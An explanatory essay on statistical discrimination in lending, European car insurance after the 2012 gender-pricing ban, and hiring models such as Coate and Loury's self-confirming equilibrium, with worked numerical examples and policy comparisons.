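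The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and two lawsuits are challenging it. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the later one on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. The dispute is about whether Congress intended an effects test, as the old regulation stated. The CFPB now says that the act doesn't authorize one, and argues, according to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), that the Supreme Court has not allowed disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether the courts will agree.

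Mortgage lenders still face other laws. The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, and the CFPB's rule can't change that. Some states also have their own rules, and the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down New Jersey's. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

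Pope and Sydnor's correction shows why this argument is hard to settle. The correction is neutral in one sense, because it treats applicants with the same file the same way. But the lender has to analyse race to choose the weights, and it chooses them because of their effect on a racial group. A lender that fears a claim of intentional discrimination may prefer the blind program with the inflated weight, particularly if regulators no longer ask about unequal effects.

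### Collecting race in order to correct for it

The correction requires data on race. American mortgage lenders have to collect this data for reports to the government. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, so a credit-card company that wants to check its model's weights must guess its customers' race from their names and addresses.

European data protection law also restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, but the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception for high-risk systems, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be good enough, then limit access to the data they use and delete it once they have corrected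 the bias. The exception seems to suit Pope and Sydnor's method, which needs the attribute when the lender estimates the weights but not when it scores an applicant.

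## European car insurance after gender was banned from pricing

Until December 2012, car insurers in many European Union countries could charge men and women different prices for the same cover. A 2004 directive required equal premiums in new contracts, but Article 5(2) let countries permit statistical discrimination where relevant and accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk.

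The case that ended the exemption was about life insurance. *Injustice by Generalization* describes the complaint of two Belgian men who paid more for it than women of the same age. They and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the exemption was valid. The Court of Justice struck down the exemption in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011).

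The court reasoned that the directive's purpose was equal premiums for men and women, and that it treated them as being in comparable situations when they buy insurance. An exemption with no time limit worked against that purpose, and so conflicted with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This reasoning did not depend on the insurers' statistics being wrong.

The exemption ended on 21 December 2012. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers had to set gender-neutral premiums for any contract that a customer agreed to from that date, even if they had made the offer earlier. A policy that renewed automatically didn't count as new. The ruling affected car insurance in Germany, France, Italy and several other countries, but not in Belgium or the Netherlands, where insurers already couldn't use gender to price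 it.

### Why insurers use gender and what a ban transfers

Suppose men's expected claims are 500 a year, women's are 300, and insurers have no other costs. If every insurer charged everyone 400, one could offer women 350, earn 50 on each, and leave its competitors with the men, on each of whom they would lose 100. The competitors would have to charge women less too, and premiums would move towards 500 for men and 300 for women.

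The gap between men's and women's premiums comes mostly from young drivers. On the day of the ruling, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011) cited average British premiums of £728 for men and £655 for women, but £2,976 for men and £1,694 for women at ages 17 to 20. The economics consultancy Oxera, in *Risk based pricing* (2018), reports that men and women aged 40 paid the same before the ban, because there was no evidence that their risks differed.

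If there are as many men as women, the pooled premium under a ban is 400. Each woman pays 100 more and each man pays 100 less, and the insurer still breaks even.

The result is different if women can leave. Suppose there are 150 men and 150 women, and 50 of the women would pay at most 380 for cover. Those 50 buy it at the women's price of 300 but not at the shared price of 400. When they leave, men make up 60% of the customers, and the premium has to rise to 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 300 = 420.

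| Customers | Premium before | Premium after | Total gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 men | 500 | 420 | +12,000 |
| 100 women who stay | 300 | 420 | −12,000 |
| 50 women who leave | 300 | No cover | −4,000 |

The men gain exactly what the remaining women lose, so this part is a transfer. The other 4,000 is an efficiency loss, which nobody gains. It arises because 50 women go without cover that they each valued at 380 and that would have cost 300 to provide. If a premium of 420 drove out more women, it would have to rise again. Economists call this adverse selection.

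Leaving the pool is much harder when the law requires the cover. German car owners must buy liability insurance, which pays for damage to other people, while cover for their own car is optional. If none of the 150 women could leave, the premium would stay at 400 and the ban would transfer 15,000 from women to men. There could still be some loss, because a few women might give up their cars, and a man willing to pay at most 450 for insurance would now buy it and cost the pool 500.

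People have more choice in German health insurance, where some can pick either the statutory system or a private insurer. Women cost health insurers more on average, so equal premiums made private cover more attractive to women and less attractive to men. *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection* found that women became more likely, relative to men, to switch to private insurance. This left private insurers with a costlier mix of customers and the statutory system with a cheaper one.

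Drivers need car insurance but can change insurer, and insurers still have a reason to care about their sex. An insurer that charges everyone 400, for example, might earn 100 on each woman and lose 100 on each man. The Geneva Association (2014) warns that insurers may pay higher commissions for customers of the lower-risk sex. The European Commission's guidelines also allow insurers to aim their advertising at women, as long as they don't turn men away.

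### Premiums before and after the ban

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, compared men and women with similar cars, mileage and other characteristics. They used about 37,700 liability policies that one German insurer had in 2011, before the ban, so they could only predict its effect, not measure it. The ideal study would compare countries that had to change their car premiums with countries such as Belgium that did not.

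At ages 21 to 25, men paid €129 more than comparable women. Premiums differed little between 26 and 65, and between 71 and 75 women paid €37 more. The ban should therefore help young men and old women. Women made up about 62% of the 21-to-25-year-olds in the data, so a pooled premium would be roughly €49 higher for these women and €80 lower for the men.

Gender hardly mattered for the insurer as a whole. Dropping it from the model reduced the explained share of the variation in premiums from 83.9% to 83.6%, partly because only 4% of customers were aged 21 to 25.

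The young women's increase might also be smaller than €49, because engine power and other inputs can partly stand in for gender, as the credit marker did for race. Men aged 21 to 25 had cars averaging 78 kilowatts, compared with 59 for women. Aseervatham and colleagues calculated that if insurers simply dropped gender, young women would pay significantly less than under Pope and Sydnor's averaging correction. For most other ages, the two methods gave almost the same premiums.

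Fusco and Porrini (2020), in *Less Discrimination, More Gender Inequality*, studied prices after the ban. Using Italian data from 2011 to 2014, they found that the difference between men's and women's premiums grew. But with data from only one country, it is hard to separate the ban's effect from that of other changes in the Italian market in those years.

A later Italian study, *Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025), tested whether sex itself still affects quotes. In January 2024, the researchers made 7,680 requests for invented drivers on a comparison website and compared pairs of drivers who differed in only one respect. They also made pairs of identical requests to see how much quotes vary by chance.

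| Difference between the drivers | Median change, cheapest quote | Median change, average of five cheapest | Pairs within €5, average of five cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, not man | €0 | €0 | 78% |
| Looking for work, not employed | €0 | €22 | 24% |
| No qualification, not a master's degree | €0 | €99 | 29% |
| Lives in Naples, not Milan | €147 | €278 | 23% |
| Born in Morocco, not Milan | €125 | €252 | 0% |
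| None | €0 | €0 | 98% |

Sex still changed some quotes, but neither sex had a consistent advantage. Birthplace had a much larger effect, even though EU law forbids surcharges based on nationality.

Fusco and Porrini's result could still be right. Rondina and colleagues kept the car, job and mileage the same, but real men and women differ in all three, and the average gap between their premiums reflects those differences.

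British press figures are less informative, and they conflict. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported a 22% increase for women aged 17 to 19 within weeks of the ban. Newcastle University (2016) cited price quotes from the comparison site GoCompare, in which only women aged 17 to 20 saw a rise over roughly the first year, of just £9. Average quotes also change with the cars people want to insure and the general price of insurance.

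Over a longer period, the gap among young British drivers has narrowed but not closed. Men aged 17 to 20 paid about 75% more than women of that age in early 2011. From March to May 2026 they paid 47% more, £2,076 compared with £1,416, according to *Women's car insurance*, published by the comparison site Confused.com.

### Jobs, cars and driving data

Occupation may be one reason for the remaining gap. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) cites a report by Stephen McDonald, who found that British men under 50 still seemed to pay more than women because insurers could price by job title. Civil engineers, most of whom are men, paid 13% more than average, and dental nurses, most of whom are women, paid 10% less.

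The rating agency Fitch disagreed, arguing in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* that a person's job is related to how and when they drive. In a survey from before the ruling, harbour pilots got lower quotes than some nurses, although most harbour pilots were men. The highest quotes went to owners of mobile discos, who probably drive late at night.

Fitch's examples show that insurers had reasons to use occupation before the ban, but not that its weight stayed the same afterwards. The figures for engineers and nurses don't show whether it changed either, because engineers might always have paid more. Stronger evidence of a change would be that premiums for mostly male jobs rose relative to those for mostly female jobs after the ban, with the drivers' ages and cars held constant.

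Vehicle and household characteristics can also correlate with sex. *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023) found that premiums from models without gender still differed between men and women, partly because men and women differ in how often they have a second driver on the policy, and partly because men were overrepresented in some combinations of area and vehicle price.

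The Commission's guidelines permit inputs that correlate with gender if they are "true risk factors in their own right". Engine size passes this test, but a driver's size or weight does not. The test restricts which inputs an insurer may use, but not how heavily its prices may depend on them.

Insurers could replace some of these guesses with data on how each person drives. The European Commission (2012) gave driving behaviour as an example of what car insurers could use instead of sex. A British insurer called "drive like a girl" then began selling policies to both sexes if they installed a tracking device (Ledger Insights, *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination*). Such devices can record speed, braking, road type and time of day.

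As in Phelps's formula, a more precise signal of individual risk reduces the weight on the group average, so a cautious young man can pay less than a reckless young woman. Young men may still pay more on average if they drive more dangerously, but each driver's premium depends more on his or her own driving.

The technology is still limited in practice because crashes are rare. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) notes that individual trips are not labeled by risk, so researchers have to infer it from driving patterns. *Assessing Driving Risk Through Unsupervised Detection of Anomalies* (2024) suggests that this approach might avoid some fairness concerns about demographic inputs, but leaves its use in pricing to future work.

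Optional tracking can also undo part of the transfer. If careful drivers choose it and careless ones don't, premiums for the standard policy will rise, and if more women than men choose it, some of the old gap will return. *Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation* found a similar effect in annuities. Women live longer, so equal prices transfer money from men to them, but letting insurers offer a choice of contracts could halve that transfer.

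### Was there an efficiency loss?

Almost all the evidence on car insurance concerns prices, so at best it measures the transfer. To measure an efficiency loss, researchers would also need to know who gave up or bought a car or optional cover because of the ban, and how much they valued it. The German health study measures who switched, but it doesn't put a value on the loss.

A rise in the average premium could be a loss or a transfer to insurers. Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* reports evidence that equal premiums tend to be higher than the average of the separate premiums they replace. Possible reasons include the cost of new computer systems and insurers' uncertainty about who their customers will be. If the pooled premium in the example were 410, the extra 10 would be a loss if it paid for computer systems, but a transfer if the insurer kept it as profit.

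It is unclear in theory whether equal premiums reduce total welfare. Aseervatham and colleagues cite a model by Sass and Seifried in which equal premiums do reduce it, but also several authors who think the danger of adverse selection is exaggerated. For compulsory car insurance, the loss is probably small compared with the transfer between men and women, since few people can avoid buying the insurance.

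### Is it fair to charge by sex?

The Association of British Insurers (2010) defended risk-based pricing as the key to an efficient insurance market and warned that consumers would ultimately bear the costs of a ban. Risk-based pricing can also be defended as fair, since a woman whose expected claims are 300 can reasonably ask why she should pay 400 so that men, who cause more damage, can pay less.

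Supporters of equal treatment can point to a careful man whose own expected claims are also 300. Under separate prices he pays 500 because of how other men drive, and he can't change his sex to get a better price. In this view, the insurer should judge him as an individual.

Almost every factor insurers use to set a premium is a generalization. A careful 19-year-old pays for the accidents of other 19-year-olds, and the ruling lets insurers go on charging by age. The Commission explained that EU legislators had declared men and women comparable for insurance purposes but had not done the same for people of different ages. This legal distinction doesn't show why pricing by age should be morally different from pricing by gender.

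A better reason to allow pricing by age but not by sex is that people who live long enough pay both the young driver's premium and the older driver's, while most people stay the same sex all their lives. Age-based prices therefore partly even out over a lifetime, but sex-based prices do so only if the gap between men and women reverses at older ages, as it did in the German data. The public may not find this distinction convincing. In a survey of five European countries by Schmeiser, Stoermer and Wagner, cited by Aseervatham and colleagues, people generally accepted that premiums should vary, but they accepted gender and age least as pricing factors.

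## An employer whose beliefs about a group make themselves true

In the insurance example, men's expected claims were 500 a year and women's were 300, whatever insurers charged. Job skills are less fixed. People decide whether to acquire them, partly according to what they expect employers to do, so an employer's low opinion of a group can discourage its members from qualifying and thereby become accurate. The result is a self-confirming equilibrium, a stable state in which nothing the decision-maker observes contradicts its beliefs. (A false belief that nobody tests can also produce such a state, but the beliefs in this case are true.)

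Arrow sketched the idea in 1973, and Coate and Loury formalized it in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). Arrow's employers pay one group less for the same work, which is illegal and fairly easy to detect. In Coate and Loury's model, employers instead pay everyone in the same job equally but make it harder for one group to get the better job.

### Coate and Loury's model

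Two groups of workers have the same range of abilities. Everyone can do a simple job, but only qualified workers can do a skilled one. Becoming qualified takes an investment, such as working hard at school. This is harder for some people than for others, and the difficulty varies in the same way in both groups. Each worker decides whether to invest before meeting an employer.

The employer can't see who has invested. It sees the worker's group and a test score, which tends to be higher for qualified workers. The test is equally accurate for both groups. If the employer believes that a share π of a group is qualified, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular member is:

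chance qualified = π × q / [π × q + (1 − π) × u]

Here q is how often qualified workers get that score, and u is how often unqualified workers do. The employer offers the skilled job if the expected gain from a qualified worker is at least as large as the expected loss from an unqualified one. Since workers with higher scores are more likely to be qualified, the best rule is to offer the job to anyone who scores at or above a cutoff. The employer sets a higher cutoff for a group when it believes a smaller share of that group is qualified.

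Workers know roughly what cutoff to expect. For them:

gain from investing = value of the job × (chance of getting it if qualified − chance if unqualified)

A worker invests if the gain is at least as large as the cost. The gain is zero if the cutoff is so low that everyone gets the job or so high that nobody does, and it is largest somewhere in between.

In equilibrium, the employer's belief has to match what workers do in response to it:

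π = share of workers whose cost is no more than the gain, given the cutoff that an employer with belief π would choose

If only one value of π satisfies this condition, groups that start out identical must end up with the same share of qualified workers. If several values do, employers can correctly believe that one group has a larger share of qualified workers than the other.

### Two outcomes for identical groups

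Coate and Loury illustrate the model with a test that has three possible results. A clear pass proves that a worker is qualified, and a clear fail proves that the worker is unqualified. When the result is unclear, the employer relies partly on its beliefs about the group.

Suppose the skilled job is worth 100 to a worker and investment costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Half of qualified workers pass clearly, and the other half get an unclear result. Among unqualified workers, 20% get an unclear result and the rest fail clearly. A qualified hire earns the employer 1, and an unqualified hire costs it 5.

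The employer hires everyone who passes and nobody who fails. For each member of the group, its expected profit from also hiring people with unclear results is:

0.5π × 1 − 0.2(1 − π) × 5 = 1.5π − 1

This is positive only if more than two thirds of the group are qualified. The employer's decision about unclear results in turn determines how many people qualify:

| | Unclear results accepted | Unclear results rejected |
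| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the job if qualified | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of the job if unqualified | 20% | 0% |
| Gain from investing | 80 | 50 |
| Share who become qualified | 80% | 50% |
| Share hired | 84% | 25% |
| Employer's profit per applicant | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Average benefit to workers, minus investment costs | 52 | 12.5 |

If employers accept unclear results, 80% of the group qualifies, which is more than two thirds, so accepting them is profitable. If they reject them, only 50% qualifies, so rejecting is also the right decision. Employers can therefore treat two identical groups differently and make the right decision for each.

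The hiring rates differ by 59 percentage points. If employers accepted unclear results from the second group while half its members were still unqualified, they would hire 60% of the group instead of 25%. So 35 points of the gap come directly from the stricter rule, and the other 24 come from people's decisions not to qualify.

Nobody benefits from the second group's position. All its members would be better off under the other rule. Even those who would never invest would gain, because they would have a 20% chance of getting the job by luck. The employer would earn more than twice as much per applicant. The first group would be unaffected, since the employer judges each group separately.

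### The tipping point

Which outcome a group reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose that a quarter of the workers retire each round, and that the newcomers who replace them decide whether to invest according to the rule then in force. The qualified share then moves a quarter of the way towards its target each round. The target is 80% when employers accept unclear results and 50% when they reject them. Employers always know the current share. Two groups that start at 70% and 60% develop like this:

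| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group, % qualified | 70 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 79.4 |
| Second group, % qualified | 60 | 57.5 | 55.6 | 54.2 | 53.2 | 52.4 | 50.6 |

A gap of 10 points grows to almost 29, although the groups have the same investment costs and employers are never wrong about either one. Groups that started at 67% and 66% would also end up 30 points apart, because the tipping point of two thirds lies between them.

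A third equilibrium lies exactly at the tipping point, where two thirds of a group are qualified and employers neither gain nor lose by accepting unclear results. If employers happened to accept five ninths of those results, the gain from investing would be 66.7 and two thirds of the group would go on qualifying. But this equilibrium is unstable, while the outcomes at 50% and 80% survive small errors. If employers underestimated the group even slightly, they would reject all its unclear results, and the qualified share would start to fall. Coate and Loury consider equilibria of this kind an unlikely basis for lasting discrimination.

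### Why one employer cannot escape alone

An employer that understood this still couldn't fix it alone. Workers invest before they know which employer they will meet, so they respond to how employers behave on average. Suppose an employer with 1% of the jobs starts accepting unclear results from the second group. The average gain from investing and the percentage of the group that qualifies both rise from 50 to 50.3. The employer's profit per applicant from this group falls from 0.25 to less than 0.01, because it now hires many unqualified people. Switching would raise employers' profits only if those with more than five ninths of the jobs did it together, and then only after enough new workers had responded.

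Competition doesn't remove these beliefs, because they are true and a generous employer loses money. Aigner and Cain expected competition to drive out employers with false beliefs about a group. Coate and Loury leave open what would happen if employers began with different beliefs and workers could choose between employers. They also assume that the law makes employers deal with both groups. Without such a law, an employer that earns 0.60 per applicant from one group and 0.25 from the other would prefer to recruit only from the first.

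A single employer with all the jobs could escape by accepting unclear results from the second group and continuing to do so. Its profit per applicant would be zero in the first round, 0.15 in the second, and 0.26 in the third, slightly more than the 0.25 it gave up. By the sixth round, it would be ahead overall. But an employer or program that considered only the profit from each round's applicants would never begin. If someone else made the switch for it, it would switch back in the second round, when 57.5% are qualified and rejecting unclear results would earn 0.29 per applicant instead of 0.15. Accepting them becomes more profitable than rejecting them only in the fourth round, when the qualified share passes two thirds.

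### What accurate predictions cannot reveal

The employer can learn how many of the second group are qualified without hiring people with unclear results. Half of qualified workers pass clearly, so if 25% of the group passes clearly, 50% must be qualified. More data would make that estimate more precise, but it would not show the employer its own part in causing the difference between the groups.

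The same data fit two explanations. In both, half of the second group has investment costs below 50. In the first explanation, the other half has costs between 50 and 100, just as in the first group. In the second, the other half has costs above 100 and would never find it worthwhile to qualify. While employers reject unclear results, the gain from investing is 50, so half of the group qualifies under either explanation, with the same test results. The explanations predict different outcomes only under another rule. If employers accepted unclear results, 80% would qualify under the first explanation, but still only 50% under the second.

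A program trained on these records could predict each applicant's chance of being qualified perfectly, so an audit of its predictions would find no error. Group membership would also meet the conditions for being worth using, since it predicts qualification among people with unclear results and changes whether the employer hires them. To find out whether the rule caused the difference, someone would have to change the rule for enough of the market and wait for people to respond.

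Coate and Loury point out that an employer who blames the difference on the group's inherent limitations is mistaken, even though its predictions are right. But the equilibrium would persist if every employer understood the cause.

### Noisier tests and lower investment

Employers in Coate and Loury's model measure both groups equally well. Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, started instead from a test that is noisier for one group. As Fang and Moro set out the model, a worker's quality is a + bX, where a is natural ability and X is the amount of training, and the training costs cX²/2. Employers pay each worker the estimate from Phelps's formula. The best amount of training is then:

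X = (b / c) × w

where w is again the weight on the test score. If b is 1 and c is 0.05, workers choose 20 × w units. With the weights from Case 2 of the first section (0.5 and 0.25), training raises average quality from 50 to 60 in the first group and to 55 in the second. If employers could see quality directly, both groups would add 20.

Here the difference in training comes from noise in the test, and a better test would remove it. The employer's opinion of the group doesn't cause the difference, because in Phelps's formula the group mean adds the same amount to a worker's pay whether or not that worker trains. If the employer wrongly believed that the second group's average was 45, it would pay that group's members less, but they would train just as much.

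Noise can do more damage in the three-result example. Suppose the test becomes less clear for the second group, so that 60% of its qualified members and 30% of its unqualified members get unclear results. The gain from investing falls from 80 to 70 if employers accept these results, and from 50 to 40 if they reject them. Accepting them is now profitable only if more than 71.4% of the group is qualified, but only 70% would qualify if employers accepted them. The better outcome is therefore no longer possible, and the group can only end up with 40% of its members qualified.

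### Employers who choose where to direct their attention

Employers often decide how closely to examine each candidate. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) models an employer who must promote either Michael or Wendy. Each candidate chooses whether to work hard or take it easy. In the paper's numerical example, a candidate who works hard has an 80% chance of being productive, and one who takes it easy has a 60% chance. The employer can learn anything about their productivity, but more precise information takes more effort to get.

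If the employer expects Michael to work harder, its cheapest good strategy is to favour him unless Wendy is clearly better:

| | Michael more productive | Equally productive | Wendy more productive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often this happens | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| Chance that Michael is promoted | 98% | 74% | 9% |

Wendy usually wins when she is the better candidate, but loses about three quarters of the ties. The employer saves attention because it doesn't have to distinguish carefully between a tie and a case where Michael is better. It loses little, since the person it promotes is productive 90% of the time, compared with 92% if information were free.

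Working hard rather than slacking would raise Wendy's chance of promotion by about 6 percentage points and Michael's by about 10. (The paper gives 8 points for Wendy, but its formula and probabilities give 6.) If each of them would work hard only for a gain of at least, say, 7 points, Michael works hard and Wendy doesn't, as the employer expected.

This equilibrium exists only when assessing the workers is moderately difficult. When it is very easy, the employer compares the two carefully and both work hard. When it is very difficult, the employer learns so little that neither works hard. For some range between these extremes, under some further conditions, both would slack if treated fairly. The employer then earns most by discriminating, because at least one of them works and the employer has less to find out. Unlike the employers in Coate and Loury's model, this one has no wish to leave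 the equilibrium. The result depends on the two workers competing for one promotion. If the employer dealt with each separately, discrimination would not generally be the most profitable arrangement.

Echenique and Li suggest that this could explain the mixed results of training programmes that tell managers to slow down and evaluate staff more carefully. If close attention is very hard at first, making it somewhat easier could move a firm into the range where discrimination benefits it. But they don't test this, and the mixed results could have other causes.

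### When one group gains from the other's exclusion

In Coate and Loury's model, the favoured group would lose nothing if the other group reached the better outcome. Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, consider this implausible, because laws that kept black workers out of good jobs, as in the American South or apartheid South Africa, would then have been pointless for the people who passed them.

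In their model, wages adjust and production requires both skilled and simple work. When more people in one group qualify, skilled work becomes more plentiful and its value falls, while simple work becomes scarcer and its value rises. Both changes give the other group less reason to invest. One group can therefore specialize in skilled work and the other in simple work, even if only one outcome is possible when employers treat everyone the same.

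In their main example, the groups are equally large and 10% of people would train even for no reward. If employers put everyone from one group in simple jobs, the results are:

| | Excluded group | Dominant group | Both groups, treated equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share qualified | 10% | 55% | 27% |
| Wage with a high test score | 0.307 | 0.576 | 0.380 |
| Wage with a low test score | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.279 |
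| Average wage minus training costs | 0.309 | 0.416 | 0.320 |

Exclusion makes the dominant group 30% better off and the excluded group about 3% worse off. Nobody in the excluded group gains anything by training, because employers ignore its members' test scores. They can't escape by all investing in training as much as the dominant group does, because skilled work would then be worth less and neither group would keep investing at that rate. Equality would leave the dominant group worse off, which gives it a reason to resist.

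Total welfare in this example is also about 13% higher under exclusion. Employers put fewer people in the wrong job when qualified workers are concentrated in one group, because group membership is then a better guide to who is qualified. So the case for equal treatment can't always rest on efficiency, as it could in Coate and Loury's model. Moro and Norman show that members of the excluded group can lose from exclusion or, in some examples, gain from it.

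Exclusion may also need a law to sustain it. If the dominant group is small, skilled workers are so scarce that employers start to hire from the excluded group, whose members then have a reason to train. In Moro and Norman's example this happens when the dominant group makes up less than about 21% of the population. Members of a dominant group that small would also gain the most from a law reserving skilled jobs for them.

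Brundage, McGee and Tavani (2026), in *Theoretical Approaches in Stratification Economics*, reach a similar conclusion by modelling direct competition for something scarce, such as a place at a top university. If white candidates compete especially hard against Black ones, a Black candidate's best response may be to try less hard, which raises the white candidate's chances. An observer might conclude that Black candidates are less hard-working, although in this model they try just as hard as white candidates when competing within their own group.

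### Where the difference comes from

The standard criticism of Coate and Loury's model is that it explains why a gap lasts better than why it began. Nothing in the example determines which group qualifies at 80% and which at 50%. Fang and Moro say that models of this kind mostly attribute the gap's origin to history. Onuchic likewise finds that economic theory does little to explain which groups employers single out.

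History can still matter in this model. Suppose that 80% of each group is qualified at first, and the second group's test then becomes noisier, as in the example above. The second group's qualified share drifts down towards 70%. After seven rounds it falls below 71.4%, so employers begin to reject unclear results, and a round later it is 63.5%. If the test now became as accurate as the first group's, the share would still be below two thirds and would settle at 50%. An old disadvantage, such as bad schools or a legal ban, could have the same effect long after it ended. The model would then explain why the gap survived, but we would need historical evidence to show how it started.

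Whether both outcomes can exist also depends on the employer's loss from an unqualified hire and on people's investment costs. If the loss were less than 2.5, the employer would accept unclear results even from a group that was only half qualified, and the worse outcome would disappear. If the loss were more than 10, the better outcome would disappear. When investment costs range evenly from 0 to some maximum, both outcomes exist only if that maximum is between about 75 and 120. Below that range, so many people qualify even under the strict rule that employers relax it, and above it, too few qualify under the generous rule for employers to keep it.

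Coate and Loury prove that several equilibria exist under much more general conditions, provided that the skilled job is valuable enough to workers. Their theorem assumes that no test score can prove someone qualified, so it doesn't cover the three-result example. They also need further assumptions to guarantee that more than one of the equilibria with some investment is stable. Fang and Moro agree that countless cost distributions would produce several equilibria, but many others would not. Researchers can rarely observe what it costs people to become qualified, so a gap between groups alone isn't evidence of a self-confirming belief. Better evidence would come from comparing how the same people perform when managers treat them differently, as economists have done in French supermarkets.

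Brundage and colleagues cite a different criticism from the economist William Darity. He argues that theories that attribute inequality to a group's lack of skills can't explain why acquiring skills has not protected minorities from discrimination. Coate and Loury have a partial answer. In the example, qualified members of the second group get the job only half the time, while equally qualified members of the first group always get it. But the model predicts equal treatment for everyone with a clear pass, so if employers turn down minority applicants whose qualifications are beyond doubt, there must be another reason.

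## The same employer under a ban, a quota and equal acceptance of the qualified

In Coate and Loury's example, employers accept people with unclear test results from the first group, where 80% become qualified, and reject those from the second, where only 50% do. Accepting people with unclear results is profitable only if more than two thirds of their group is qualified, so no employer wants to change either rule. A law could change the rules for all employers at once, and the result would depend on what the law requires and how large the second group is.

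### A ban on using the group

Suppose that employers must follow a fully group-blind rule and see nothing but the test result. They then have to treat all unclear results alike, so their decision depends on how many applicants are qualified overall. If the second group makes up a share s of applicants:

pooled share qualified = 0.8 − 0.3s

This is above two thirds when s is below 44.4%.

| | Second group is 30% of applicants | Second group is 50% of applicants |
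| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled share qualified | 71% | 65% |
| Unclear results | Accepted | Rejected |
| Profit per applicant before the ban | 0.495 | 0.425 |
| Profit just after the ban | 0.42 | 0.325 |
| Profit in the long run | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Share of each group qualified in the long run | 80% | 50% |

When the second group is 30% of applicants, employers lose money at first, because they start accepting applicants with unclear results from that group while only half of its members are qualified. By the third round they earn more than before the ban. Once 80% of each group is qualified, repealing the ban would change nothing.

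When the groups are equally large, the ban helps nobody. The second group's hiring rate stays at 25%, while the first group's drops from 84% to 40%, then to 25% as fewer of its members choose to qualify.

Coate and Loury expected a ban to give both groups the same reason to invest, and it does in both columns. They set the ban aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer relied on. They give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions.

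### How proxies undo the ban

A program's inputs are easier to inspect than a manager's impressions, but removing group membership from them isn't enough, because other inputs can reveal it. *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a reference letter in which a biased evaluator uses words of praise as a code for one group.

Suppose that the evaluator praises 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, whether or not they are qualified, and that the second group is 30% of applicants. Among applicants without praise, 79% belong to the second group and only 56% are qualified, so a group-blind employer rejects those with unclear results but still accepts praised applicants with unclear results. The stricter rule therefore applies to 90% of the second group. In the long run, 53% of the second group qualify, compared with 77% of the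 first, although every employer obeys the ban.

Zhu proves that a regulator can't reliably detect such a pattern if the data contain no record of group membership. Without that record, biased letters can produce the same data as honest letters describing real qualities that the test misses, so a regulator who leaves the honest letters alone must leave the biased ones alone too. The "mistaken identity" rule, like Pope and Sydnor's correction, avoids this problem because it uses data on group membership to set the weights, so a letter that only reveals the group has no effect.

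### Short-run cost and long-run gain

Employers could also solve the problem without any ban, by accepting the second group's unclear results until enough of its members qualify. If they all do this, their profit per applicant from the group is:

profit after t rounds = 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.75^t

As with the single employer that had all the jobs, profit starts at zero, passes the strict rule's 0.25 in the third round and makes up the early shortfall by the sixth. An employer should therefore agree only if it plans for at least six rounds.

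Few firms plan that far ahead if the rounds are long. A quarter of the workers retire each round, so a round lasts about ten years if careers last forty. An employer with an unlimited horizon would switch only if it valued each round's profit at more than 74% of the previous round's. With ten-year rounds, that means discounting the future by no more than about 3% a year.

Even a patient employer has to collect the gain itself for the switch to be worthwhile. Suppose that only employers with half the jobs switch, and that 65% of the second group of applicants eventually qualifies. The employers that switched earn 0.30 per applicant from that group, up from 0.25, but the others earn 0.325 without having given anything up. An employer is better placed to collect the gain from its own staff. Coate and Loury note that promotion often depends on what people learned in their early years at a firm.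 A firm that understood this would experiment with its promotion standards, and it would keep most of the benefit if more of its staff became promotable.

The situation changes again if one AI vendor screens applicants for many employers, because applicants then prepare for the vendor's rule. If a vendor with 60% of the jobs accepted the second group's unclear results, 68% of the group would eventually qualify, just enough to make acceptance profitable for other employers. But reaching that share would take about ten rounds, and until then the vendor's clients would earn less from this group than their competitors would. Clients who judge the vendor by this year's hires would leave before that happened.

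The vendor's program could find the plan only if its reward counted future applicants and it had some basis for predicting that they would respond. More accurate predictions alone wouldn't lead it to the plan, either.

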